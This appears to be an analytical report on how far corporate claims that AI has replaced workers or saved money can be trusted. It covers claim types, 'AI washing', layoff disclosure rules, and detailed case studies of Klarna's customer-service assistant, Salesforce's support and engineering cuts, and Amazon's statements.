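# How reliable are corporate announcements of AI productivity and workforce replacement

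## What companies claim about AI and jobs, and what can test a claim

Some companies say how many employees' work an artificial intelligence (AI) system now does, some say how much money AI has saved, and many name AI as a reason for cutting jobs. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21% of the cuts counted in that period by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tallies layoff announcements. Each citation is an attribution, meaning the employer's own statement of why it is cutting jobs, and does not measure the cause. How reliable an attribution is depends on what exactly the employer claimed and on whether there is another record to check it against.

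On 22 October 2026 the British bank Barclays said it was cutting about 5,000 jobs, 5% of its workforce, as it used AI and other technology to lower its costs. According to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), 1,000 of the roles had already gone, the rest would go by the end of the year, and about 60% were in support functions such as software development. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that executives spoke of "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive" and that the bank expected £1.1 billion of gross savings the next year. The chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, also called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake".

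Barclays' announcement could mean that AI tools already do the work of 1,000 people, that the bank expects the tools to do the work of the other 4,000 soon, or that each remaining developer now gets more done. The bank could also be carrying out a savings programme it would have carried out anyway. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because the bank's cost-cutting and modernisation programme is so broad. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how many of the 5,000 cuts each explanation accounts for.

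### Six kinds of claim

The most demanding claim is realised substitution, meaning that an AI system already does work that people once did, at acceptable quality, so the company needs fewer people. Checking this claim requires knowing which work the system has taken over. Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast hold that a layoff plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Once the company has named the work, the claim can be tested against the system's log of completed cases, the share it handed back to people, the rate of errors and complaints, and the size of the team before and after, including contractors. If the company hires for the same work again a few months later, or sends it to a contractor, the claim is doubtful.

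An anticipatory cut is one a company makes because it expects AI to do the work later. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) notes that the computer maker HP has said its AI initiatives will lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts by 2028. No record can confirm such a claim when the company makes it, but a reader can check whether the company has a working system, and later whether output and quality held up without the people. Anticipatory cuts seem to be common. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Rumage cites, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI's efficiencies, while 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had already put to use. The 2% leaves out small reductions, so the true gap is probably narrower. A cut made before the technology was ready may still look well judged a year later, because AI systems are improving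 quickly.

A full-time-equivalent claim converts AI's output into a number of workers, whether or not anyone lost a job, so headcount can neither confirm nor refute it. The payments company Klarna made such a claim when it compared its assistant with 700 agents. The result depends heavily on how long a person would have taken to do the same work. If an assistant closes a million customer chats a year and a person would have needed six minutes for each, that makes 100,000 hours, or about 62 people working 1,600 hours a year. If the assistant mostly gets easy chats that a person would have closed in three minutes, the same million chats come to 31 people. Testing the claim therefore requires records of the number of cases, the time staff took over cases of the same difficulty, and the share of customers who came back because the first answer had failed.

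Claims of avoided hiring are harder to test because they depend on what would have happened to the same jobs or output without AI. Hiring plans from before the company adopted the tool would help, but companies rarely publish them. Without those plans, a reader can compare the company with similar employers. A Financial Times article in The Irish Times cites figures from the jobs site Indeed showing that in July 2026 postings were 12.6% lower than a year earlier in the UK and 2.8% lower in the US. A British company that advertised 10% fewer jobs that summer was therefore roughly in line with its market, so the drop alone wouldn't show that AI had reduced its hiring. Still, claims of avoided hiring may be more believable than claims of AI layoffs. In the same article, Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, says that AI does enable much of the decline in hiring,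 because people can do a little more with less, but that she does not find the big layoff announcements credible.

Companies sometimes report gross savings, which leave out what they spent to achieve them. A company that saves £100 million in wages but spends £60 million on software, computing and redundancy pay has a net saving of £40 million. Barclays described its £1.1 billion figure as gross, and in the third quarter alone it took £201 million in what it calls structural cost actions. A full year's accounts can refute a claim of large savings if costs have not fallen and the business has not grown, but they cannot establish that AI produced the saving.

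Finally, a company may state the share of a task that AI does, such as the proportion of its code that AI writes or of its customer enquiries that AI resolves. System logs can verify this share if the company defines what it counted. Treating it as a share of jobs can overstate AI's effect, because the task is usually only part of a job. For example, if a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and an AI tool writes half of that code, the developer saves perhaps 15% of the week, minus the time spent checking the tool's work.

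### Two meanings of AI washing

Critics call doubtful claims of all these kinds "AI washing". The phrase has two meanings, and they call for different evidence.

"AI washing" originally meant overstating what a company's AI does. The research firm Gartner (2017) applied the term, modeled on "greenwashing", to software vendors when more than 1,000 of them described themselves as AI vendors or said their products used AI. Regulators adopted this meaning. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. The two firms agreed to pay a total of $400,000.

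By early 2026 the phrase had also come to mean blaming AI for decisions that had other causes. Rumage quotes the market research firm Forrester as writing that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature applications ready to fill the roles. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in February that some companies were blaming AI for unrelated layoffs. In November, *Australian companies face 'AI washing' claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reported the same charge against companies that cited AI while moving work abroad.

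"AI-washing" can mean overstating a company's AI capability or blaming job cuts on AI, and the second meaning grew out of the first. In the cases Forrester describes, the employer does both by implying a capability it does not have and using it to explain a cut. TechSpot similarly describes the newer usage as blaming cuts on tools that are not yet operating at scale. But a company can also blame AI for cuts without overstating its capability. A bank may have excellent AI tools and cite them to explain job cuts it is making because its bond traders had a bad quarter. Researchers also use the term in different ways. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) is about gaps between companies' talk of AI and their actions, while *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) uses the term for layoffs and offers "redundancy washing" as a synonym.

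If a company is accused of AI washing for overstating what its system can do, an investigator can settle the charge by inspecting the system. It is much harder to prove that a company falsely blamed AI for job cuts, since this depends on its motive and on whether it would have made the cuts without AI. An employer can nearly always reply that AI was one reason among several. The accusers have interests too. Unite, the union that accused Barclays of using AI as an "excuse", was trying to save its members' jobs.

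### The records and who checks them

Later accounts, filings and data can narrow the possibilities, but how thoroughly anyone checks them varies a good deal. The main ones compare roughly as follows under US rules.

| Record | What a reader can learn | Who checks it | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Revenue, costs and usually headcount for a full year, with management's explanation | Outside auditors check the accounts, and read the rest only for consistency with them | SEC penalties and shareholder lawsuits, if the matter would be important to a reasonable investor |
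| Listing prospectus | Several years of accounts, business claims and risks, before a company first sells shares to the public | Auditors, the banks selling the shares, and SEC staff | Buyers can sue the company over an important error without proving intent |
| Quarterly accounts | Costs and revenue soon after an announcement | Auditors, in a lighter review | As for the annual report |
| WARN notice | Date, place and size of a large layoff | State officials receive it; workers can sue over a missing one | Back pay if notice is missing; little for a wrong reason |
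| Payroll data | Who worked for whom each month, and at what pay | Employers, workers and tax authorities, who all have money at stake | Tax and wage penalties, though nobody gives a reason for a job cut here |
| Survey | Reasons and expectations across many firms | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
| Experiment | The difference AI makes to a defined task | Reviewers, and anyone who repeats it | The researchers' reputation |

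Auditors test the wage bill but not the accompanying claim that AI lowered it, and nobody outside the company checks an executive's earnings-call remarks beforehand. Such remarks still carry risk. The SEC used its 2024 cases to warn listed companies about false claims of AI adoption, and David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) sees serious consequences for a company if regulators conclude that it misled investors about the reason for its layoffs.

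Some employers must now address AI directly in WARN notices, the layoff notices named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. Federal law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). New York's own law covers companies with 50 or more employees. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to its form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the next year or so, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Rumage notes that they included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which cite AI efficiencies elsewhere.

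Giella suggests that either AI is not driving layoffs or employers are not reporting their reasons accurately. Another possible explanation is that an employer who cuts jobs in expectation of AI might leave the box blank in good faith, since no automation has yet contributed to the cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, and on whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The blank boxes are weak evidence that AI replaced nobody, but somewhat better evidence that some companies talk about AI more freely to investors than to a labour department.

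More such records are coming. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to address AI and other technological change in their WARN notices. From July 2027, California will require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI, and the state will publish quarterly totals. The California law leaves the size thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, but supporters were still asking the governor to sign it in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Even if employers report honestly, WARN notices will not cover hiring freezes, small layoffs or jobs abroad.

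People sometimes admit in surveys what they would not put in a filing. In a Resume.org survey that Rumage cites, nearly 60% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI's role in cuts or reduced hiring because it is received better than citing financial constraints. But a manager's estimate of what AI has done is still an opinion. Experiments are the best way to estimate what would have happened without AI, because they give an AI tool to some workers at random and withhold it from others. These experiments usually cover a task over days or weeks, though, and a company's staffing depends on much else. Payroll data cover whole careers and thousands of firms, but researchers have to infer the cause by comparing occupations that AI affects more with those it affects less.

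### Why headcount proves little

Companies most often offer headcount as proof, but headcount changes for many reasons. One is attrition, when a company doesn't replace people who leave. A company that loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces none of them will be 19% smaller after two years without dismissing anyone. Headcount also falls when a company sells a division or hands work to a contractor, at home or abroad.

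Some companies are cutting staff they should not have hired. Manish Jain, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Rumage that many organisations "went overboard on hiring" during and after the pandemic and now use AI as a façade for layoffs. Others are cutting jobs to free up money for AI. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would help fund further investment in AI, which is not evidence that AI does the work of those 1,600 people.

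Falling demand is the most confusing case because AI can cause that too. The education company Chegg cut 45% of its workforce in October 2025, citing the "new realities of AI", which had led to steep declines in its traffic and revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame*. AI may well have caused those layoffs, but by drawing away Chegg's customers rather than by doing its employees' work. Job numbers can also mislead in the other direction, because a company whose sales are growing fast may keep or add staff while AI takes over much of their former work.

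Ratios such as output per employee have all of these problems too. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, $300 million of revenue and $200 million of gross profit (revenue minus direct costs), so gross profit per employee is $200,000. The company moves its 200 support staff to a contractor. The same people answer the same calls, and the contractor charges what their wages and benefits used to cost. Revenue and gross profit stay the same, but with 800 employees, gross profit per employee rises 25% to $250,000. If the company also introduced a useless AI assistant that month, the chief executive could truthfully say that gross profit per employee had risen 25% since the company adopted AI. Someone with the full accounts could see the problem, because total costs, including the contractor's fees, have not changed.

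## Klarna's assistant and the work of 700 agents

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that a customer service assistant it had built with OpenAI was "doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". The company said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had dropped 25%, and that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

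The announcement gave the share of a task that the assistant handled, claimed it did the work of 700 full-time agents and forecast savings, all based on one month's use. Klarna was also moving towards a share listing, which it completed in September 2025. The listing required it to publish a prospectus and then quarterly accounts, so outsiders can check this claim against a longer record than is available for most.

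### How 2.3 million chats become 700 agents

The figure of 700 depends on how long a human agent would have spent on each chat. If each agent works 1,600 hours a year, or about 133 a month, 700 agents work about 93,000 hours a month. Across 2.3 million chats, that is about 2.4 minutes of staff time per chat. If Klarna had used the 11 minutes that customers previously needed, the same calculation would have given about 3,160 agents.

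That would have been more people than Klarna used for all its customer service. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". The 11 minutes presumably include time customers spent waiting, and chat agents often deal with several customers at once. So Klarna could easily have inflated its number by using the 11 minutes, but it didn't.

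Siemiatkowski's figures also suggest that the assistant may have handled mostly short, easy questions. It took two-thirds of the chats but replaced only 23% of the agents (700 out of 3,000). If the agents had done nothing but chat, each chat left to them would have needed more than six times as much staff time as each one the assistant took. The real ratio is probably lower, since agents probably had other work too, such as phone calls and disputes.

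The mix of requests also affects the quality figures. Once an assistant handles the simple requests, human agents get the disputes and the angry customers, so their satisfaction scores tend to fall. The assistant could then match the human average even if a person would have handled the same chats better. The drop in repeat inquiries would be stronger evidence if Klarna had compared similar questions before and after the launch.

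Some of the 2.3 million chats may not have replaced any human work. A customer who expects an 11-minute exchange may look up the answer or give up, but might ask an assistant that replies immediately at any hour. If 10% of the chats were of this kind, the assistant did the work of 630 agents rather than 700. If its mistakes also sent an extra 10% of chats back to a person, who spent six minutes on each, those chats would take 23,000 hours a month, or the work of about 170 agents, leaving roughly 460. Both percentages are only illustrations, and Klarna's report of fewer repeat inquiries is evidence against the second, but modest changes like these could remove a third of the total.

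Klarna may have calculated the 700 figure differently. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company needed 700 fewer agents than it usually used. If he meant agents it had stopped paying for, the figure already includes the deductions above, and Klarna's supplier invoices would confirm it. But a month is very little time to measure a lasting fall in demand for agents, let alone to cut the contracts.

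### Whose jobs they were, and what Klarna saved

The 700 agents worked for large outsourcing firms that Klarna hired, not for Klarna itself. "Klarna does not employ customer service agents ourselves," Siemiatkowski said in the same interview. He also said the assistant had nothing to do with Klarna's 2022 layoffs of roughly 800 people, none of whom were customer service agents. The outsourcing firms may have dismissed the agents, moved them to other clients or let them leave without replacing them, and Klarna's records would not show which.

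Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for these suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. By his description, the figure is a gross saving that leaves out OpenAI's fees and the wages of the engineers who built and maintain the assistant, although Klarna had called it a profit improvement in its announcement. At the first month's pace, the assistant would handle about 27.6 million chats a year, so the saving would be about $1.45 per chat before the cost of running the assistant.

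The forecast was close, by Klarna's own account. Klarna wrote in its March 2025 prospectus that the assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time agents and had "delivered $39 million of cost savings in 2024", according to The Information. A figure in a prospectus deserves more weight than one in a press release, although auditors do not usually verify such savings.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs were $203 million in 2024. If they would otherwise have been $39 million higher, the assistant cut them by about 16%. The Information called the savings "pitifully small" beside Klarna's total expenses of $2.9 billion, of which they are about 1.3%. That comparison is less fair because the total includes credit losses and interest on Klarna's funding, which an assistant that answers customers cannot reduce.

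Klarna's accounts don't show that the assistant saved $39 million. The newsletter Fintech Takes pointed out that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then to $203 million in 2024. The first drop was 16% and the second 15%. Perhaps the earlier savings had run out and costs would have risen in 2024 without the assistant, since the value of purchases made through Klarna grew 27% over the two years. Or the cost-cutting of 2023 may have continued, and the assistant contributed less than $39 million. Choosing between these explanations would require seeing the supplier contracts and the number of customer enquiries.

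Klarna made a profit of $21 million in 2024, but Fintech Takes found in the prospectus that this included a net gain of $171 million from selling Klarna Checkout, which ran online payment pages for shops. So AI alone did not return the company to profit, though Fortune (2024) had raised that possibility when it covered the announcement.

### Why Klarna's own workforce halved

The 700 agents were outsourced and never counted in Klarna's headcount, so they can't explain why it fell. Press accounts often mention the two together as if one explained the other.

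Banking Dive reports the prospectus figures for 2022 to 2024. The 2025 figure is calculated from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a results filing which reports that headcount was 49% lower than at the end of 2022.

| End of year | Full-time employees | Change | Events that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | | Klarna laid off about 800 people |
| 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | Klarna stopped hiring in October |
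| 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | The assistant went live; Klarna sold Klarna Checkout |
| 2025 | About 2,800 | About −18% | Klarna listed its shares |

Klarna's headcount fell by 1,175 in 2023, before the assistant went live. This was over 40% of the three-year fall. Other AI tools may have contributed, since Siemiatkowski told CBS News that staff already had an AI "co-pilot". But the hiring freeze covered only the last three months of 2023, so slower hiring earlier in the year or late departures from the 2022 layoffs must account for some of the drop.

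Attrition can explain nearly all of the fall in headcount after that. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and none are replaced, 5,527 employees become about 2,830 after three years, which is almost exactly the number Klarna reached. Klarna has consistently said that it shrank this way. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that the company "laid off workers" when it introduced the assistant, but Siemiatkowski said in early 2024 that the launch would bring no layoffs in the short term, and Klarna (2025) again attributed the fall to "natural attrition" on its November 2025 earnings call. Any staff who left with Klarna Checkout would also lower the count, and Klarna's headline percentages do not show them separately.

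AI may still have helped Klarna get its work done when it stopped replacing people who left, even as its revenue doubled. According to Banking Dive, Klarna's prospectus attributed the reduction to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount", to AI, and to concentrating on what mattered to its mission. Dropping projects to concentrate on that mission would reduce the need for staff even if AI took over no work. To separate the effects of the three, one would need to know which jobs Klarna left empty and who or what does those tasks now.

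In August 2024 Siemiatkowski named a further aim of about 2,000 employees, a figure Klarna was using internally without "a specific deadline" (Fortune, 2024). At the end of 2025 the company still had about 800 more than that. Without a deadline the aim can't be missed, so a forecaster can learn little from it beyond the direction management wants.

Klarna's pay bill has also fallen much less than its headcount. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that headcount fell to 2,907 while average pay rose by nearly 60%. These figures imply that total pay was only about a sixth lower than in 2022. Siemiatkowski has been open about promising employees a share of the gains from AI, partly to win their support for using it, as Fortune reported in December 2024.

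Klarna's preferred measure is revenue per employee, which it put at $1.24 million for 2025, 3.6 times the 2022 level. Halving the staff doubles this ratio by itself, and revenue growth accounts for most of the remaining increase. Part of that growth came from longer loans, which charge customers interest but require Klarna to set aside more for defaults. The ratio also excludes outsourced agents. In 2024, when Klarna still needed more than 2,000 of them, counting them would have increased its workforce by more than half.

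### The reversal that was reported in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost in organising its customer service, which had lowered quality. Klarna had started a pilot in which people would answer customers remotely, with flexible hours, and he wanted customers always to be able to speak to a human. Many readers took this to mean that Klarna had dropped its AI and rehired the people it had replaced.

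Klarna kept the assistant running and replied that it remained an AI-first company. It had not dismissed any agents of its own, so it had none to rehire. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online book, argues that the change was "a calibration", in which Klarna added a small group of people for complex and emotional cases. Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News in 2024 that customers should still be able to speak to a human.

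But the chief executive's admission that quality had suffered can't be explained only as a misunderstanding by the press. He was preparing to sell shares and had little to gain from saying it, so his remark deserves more weight than the company's praise of its own system. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. Perhaps satisfaction stayed high on average while the difficult cases went badly, or perhaps Klarna had cut too deeply into the human service behind the assistant. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted on their AI strategy".

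Klarna may also have needed more people in support than it had planned for. Shortly before the listing, it was telling some staff that their roles were no longer required and moving them into customer support, according to three unnamed employees in a report summarised in Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*. Their accounts are not enough to establish how many people moved, or whether Klarna was short of agents or just finding work for staff it no longer needed elsewhere.

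In November 2025, on Klarna's first earnings call as a listed company, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. Klarna had clearly not given up on the assistant, but 853 was only a small increase on the figure in its prospectus, which was already more than 800. Klarna's active customers increased by 28% during 2025, from 92 million to 118 million. If the workload had grown at the same rate and the assistant had kept its share, it would have been doing the work of more than 1,000 agents by the end of the year. Customers may have needed less help, the assistant may have handled a smaller share of the work, or Klarna may have changed how it counts.

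Siemiatkowski gave no period for the $60 million. *Building an Agentic Enterprise* treats it as an annual figure, which would mean that annual savings had risen by half since 2024, and the saving per replaced agent from about $49,000 to $70,000. If he meant the total since launch, the assistant saved $39 million in 2024 but only about $21 million in the first nine months of 2025, a fall of more than a quarter in its annual rate. The $60 million is of little use until Klarna says which period it covers.

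### The accounts up to the third quarter of 2026

Klarna's customer service costs fit the claim that the company can serve more people without a matching rise in spending. Klarna spent $51 million on customer service and operations in the last quarter of 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. The increase was 10%, or 2% after adjusting for currency movements, while revenue grew 38%. The quarterly cost per active customer fell from about 50 cents to 43 cents. Large companies' costs per customer often fall as they grow, so the assistant may not explain the whole drop, but a service in serious trouble would probably have cost more.

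Klarna's broader efficiency claim has since weakened. In November 2025 the company reported that its adjusted operating expenses had risen only 2% since 2022, while revenue per employee had tripled. These adjusted expenses cover technology, marketing, customer service and administration, but exclude credit losses, funding and share-based pay. The omitted share-based pay is sizeable. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers its Swedish holding company, lists it at 1,499 million kronor for the year, up from 901 million in 2024.

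In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million, up 12% on a year earlier, and a net loss of $65 million. Revenue after transaction costs was $371 million and adjusted operating profit was $21 million, which implies adjusted operating expenses of about $350 million. Those expenses had been $295 million a year earlier, according to American Banker's *Klarna lays out neobank aspirations*, so they rose by about 19%, faster than revenue. Adjusted operating profit was higher in the second quarter, at $91 million on revenue of $1,042 million, but Klarna's results (2026) imply similar expenses of about $355 million.

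Rising costs undercut the broader story that AI lets Klarna keep growing at a flat cost. They don't refute the claim about the assistant, because Klarna may be spending elsewhere what it saves on customer service. It was already spending more elsewhere at the end of 2025, when technology and product development costs were up 44% in a year as it added engineering capacity. The financial highlights in the November 2026 release include neither headcount nor customer service costs, though Klarna had featured the fall in headcount in its February release. It had 122 million active customers by then, 7% more than a year earlier.

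### What outsiders can and cannot confirm

The best-supported part of Klarna's claim is that the assistant took over a large amount of routine customer service and reduced what the company paid its suppliers. Klarna reported a saving in a prospectus that was almost as large as it had forecast, and its service costs have since grown far more slowly than its business. The claim has held up better than stories of a failed experiment suggest. But Siemiatkowski's admission counts against the claim that service was as good as before, at least for some customers.

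The figure of 700 agents is an estimate that only Klarna can check. It is plausible given the volume of chats, and lower than a careless calculation would give, but it could be several hundred too high if many chats were new demand or ended up with a human agent anyway. The cost of running the assistant is also hard to determine from outside, so nobody can calculate a net saving from the $39 million. No published figure connects the assistant to the loss of 2,700 jobs at Klarna itself, and the company could have made most of those reductions simply by not hiring.

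## Salesforce and Amazon job cuts and their changing explanations

Salesforce and Amazon changed their explanations within months, whereas Klarna repeated its claim about AI for two years with only small changes to the figures. Both chief executives first linked AI to a smaller workforce, and both companies later denied that AI was behind particular cuts. Outsiders can check some of these statements against headcounts and layoff notices, and some against each other.

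### The 4,000 support jobs at Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. Businesses use one of its products, Agentforce, to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. At the end of August 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Fox Business' *Salesforce cuts 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO says*. As evidence, Benioff said that AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*).

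This was a claim that AI had already replaced 44% of the support team's roles. Many readers took it to mean that Salesforce had dismissed 4,000 people, which Benioff had not said. Salesforce then told journalists that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other areas. It told People Matters that it was handling fewer support cases and no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles. In February 2026 a spokesperson said in a statement that "Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 employees", according to *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026). The company attributed the change to internal moves, unfilled vacancies and natural attrition.

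Salesforce did not say in any of these statements how many people it dismissed. If the "hundreds" of staff it redeployed were fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 of the 4,000 must have left the company. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* puts the whole reduction within eight months. Losing a third of a team in eight months is an annual rate of about 45%, more than twice the rate that would explain Klarna's shrinkage. Attrition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reduction, unless Benioff was counting contractors or describing a longer period.

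Salesforce may have redeployed more people than it later said. March (2025), in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling*, reports that the company had earlier hinted at redeploying 4,500 support agents, and that Benioff wrote in July of "thousands" of redeployed employees across the company. But about a year after it introduced the AI agent, Salesforce put the number of redeployed support engineers at "hundreds". It did dismiss some staff, cutting 93 jobs in Washington state in September 2025, but outsiders cannot tell how many of those jobs were among the 4,000.

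Salesforce as a whole did not shrink. It had more than 76,400 employees in January 2025, according to Outlook Business, and Salesforce (2026) reported 83,334 in its annual report a year later. The two totals are not directly comparable because Salesforce finished buying Informatica, a data-management company, in the last quarter of that year. But unless Informatica brought more than about 6,900 people, the rest of Salesforce had at least as many employees as before. Salesforce was also adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services. These figures support Benioff's description of a "rebalanced" headcount, but they don't show that AI took over the work of the missing support staff.

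### Whether the agent could have done that much work

A rough calculation suggests that AI accounts for only part of the reduction. Salesforce reported that Agentforce handled 2.6 million conversations on its help site in about a year and resolved 63% of customers' questions. That is about 1.6 million resolved conversations. If the 4,000 people each worked 1,600 hours a year, they worked 6.4 million hours in total, or nearly four hours for every conversation the agent resolved, compared with the 2.4 minutes per conversation implied by Klarna's claim.

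Faults in business software take much longer to resolve than questions about a late payment. Salesforce's human staff handled about 1.5 million conversations over roughly eight months, while the team shrank from 9,000 to 5,000. That is between about three and a half and six and a half hours of staff time per conversation, including time spent on other work. The agent could therefore have done the work of 4,000 people if its conversations were about as demanding as the ones staff handled, but they were probably easier. Salesforce's annual report describes the agent as automating "simple and repetitive tasks", and some customers who asked it a question would otherwise have searched the help pages. If each resolved conversation saved one hour of staff time, the agent did the work of about 1,000 people.

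Salesforce published the 2.6 million figure as the total for a year in one account and as the total after "a few months" in another. The year is more likely, because Benioff cited 1.5 million at the end of August. If the shorter period were right, the annual volume would be larger and the claim of 4,000 easier to believe.

Other evidence on the agent's quality is limited. Mitchell describes a former employee who called Benioff's account a lie and the AI "not ready for primetime", but gives no data from that person. Bacudo quotes critics who said unreliable agents had forced Salesforce back to fixed rules. In their example, a home-security company's agent sometimes failed to send customers a survey, so Salesforce and the company set up an automatic trigger instead. Salesforce replied that mixing AI with fixed rules was a deliberate and common design. The example involves a customer's system,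 so it is weak evidence about Salesforce's own help site.

Observers cited by Mitchell said that ServiceNow, a rival software company, had steady headcount while its AI agents deflected 75% of support queries. If that is right, a company with an agent as good as Salesforce's or better does not have to cut its support team. Managers choose whether to use the gain to reduce staff, speed up service or grow more.

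Salesforce also sells the technology it was praising, so its support team served as a demonstration for buyers. Agentforce had reached $800 million in annual recurring revenue by January 2026, equal to about 2% of the company's revenue that year, but it had grown 169% in twelve months. Buyers should not expect the results Salesforce reports for itself. In the same annual report, Benioff tells shareholders that Southwest Airlines' agent resolves 20% of the airline's requests on its own, less than a third of Salesforce's reported rate.

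In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly called Intercom, whose agent answers customer-service queries. Salesforce said Fin would suit smaller businesses that need to start quickly, while Agentforce allows more customisation. The purchase could be evidence against Benioff's account, since a company with an excellent support agent might not need to buy another. It is also strong evidence that Salesforce believes in the technology, because it was committing billions to it. But the purchase does not help establish how many people Agentforce replaced in 2025.

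### The 13-day migration and the August 2026 notices

By 2026 Benioff was making a similar argument about engineers. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that he planned to add no software engineers because AI had raised their productivity by more than 30%. Salesforce's main example was a migration of existing software to a new design, which its teams had estimated would take 231 days. They finished it in 13 days using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

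The job was to move 33 API endpoints, where other programs send requests to the software. Engineers wrote the rules and built reference examples, then the agent repeatedly built, fixed and tested the code until it passed. Salesforce reported fewer incidents than in a traditional migration. The result is plausible because the work was repetitive and the tests could catch many mistakes automatically. But the 231 days were a forecast by Salesforce's own teams, and the speed-up would be smaller if the 13 days exclude the time engineers spent preparing the rules and examples.

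Even if the 18-fold speed-up is right, most engineering work cannot have sped up nearly that much. A 30% rise in productivity means that engineers do the same work in 23% less time. If AI had sped up only migrations like this one, such migrations would need to make up about a quarter of all engineering work to produce that gain. A forecaster should therefore start from the 30%, which covers the whole department, and treat the migration as an example of what is possible under good conditions.

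In August 2026 Salesforce notified officials that it would cut 133 jobs starting 5 October, 59 in Washington state and 74 in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is cutting 133 more jobs. The filings don't mention AI* that this was the company's third round of cuts that year. Salesforce said in the Washington notice that the cuts did not result from relocation or contracting out. Most of the jobs were in engineering, including software and technical support, but a vice president of sustainability was also on the list.

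The cuts are consistent with the June claim. If AI lets engineers do 30% more, a company that does not want 30% more software needs fewer engineers. But 133 jobs are under 0.2% of Salesforce's staff, and the company was hiring senior engineers from Microsoft around the same time. It may have wanted different skills or fewer managers. Slow growth is another possible reason. Salesforce (2026) reported that revenue rose 11% to $11.3 billion in the quarter to July, but that included $456 million from its acquisition of Informatica. Without the acquisition, revenue would have grown by only about 6%.

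### Amazon's explanations, June 2025 to December 2026

In a June 2025 memo to staff, which Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy predicted that the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He wrote that the eventual outcome was hard to know, but that over the next few years "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce". Soon afterwards, he told CNBC that "fewer people" would do some of the jobs that AI automates, as Fortune (2025) reported.

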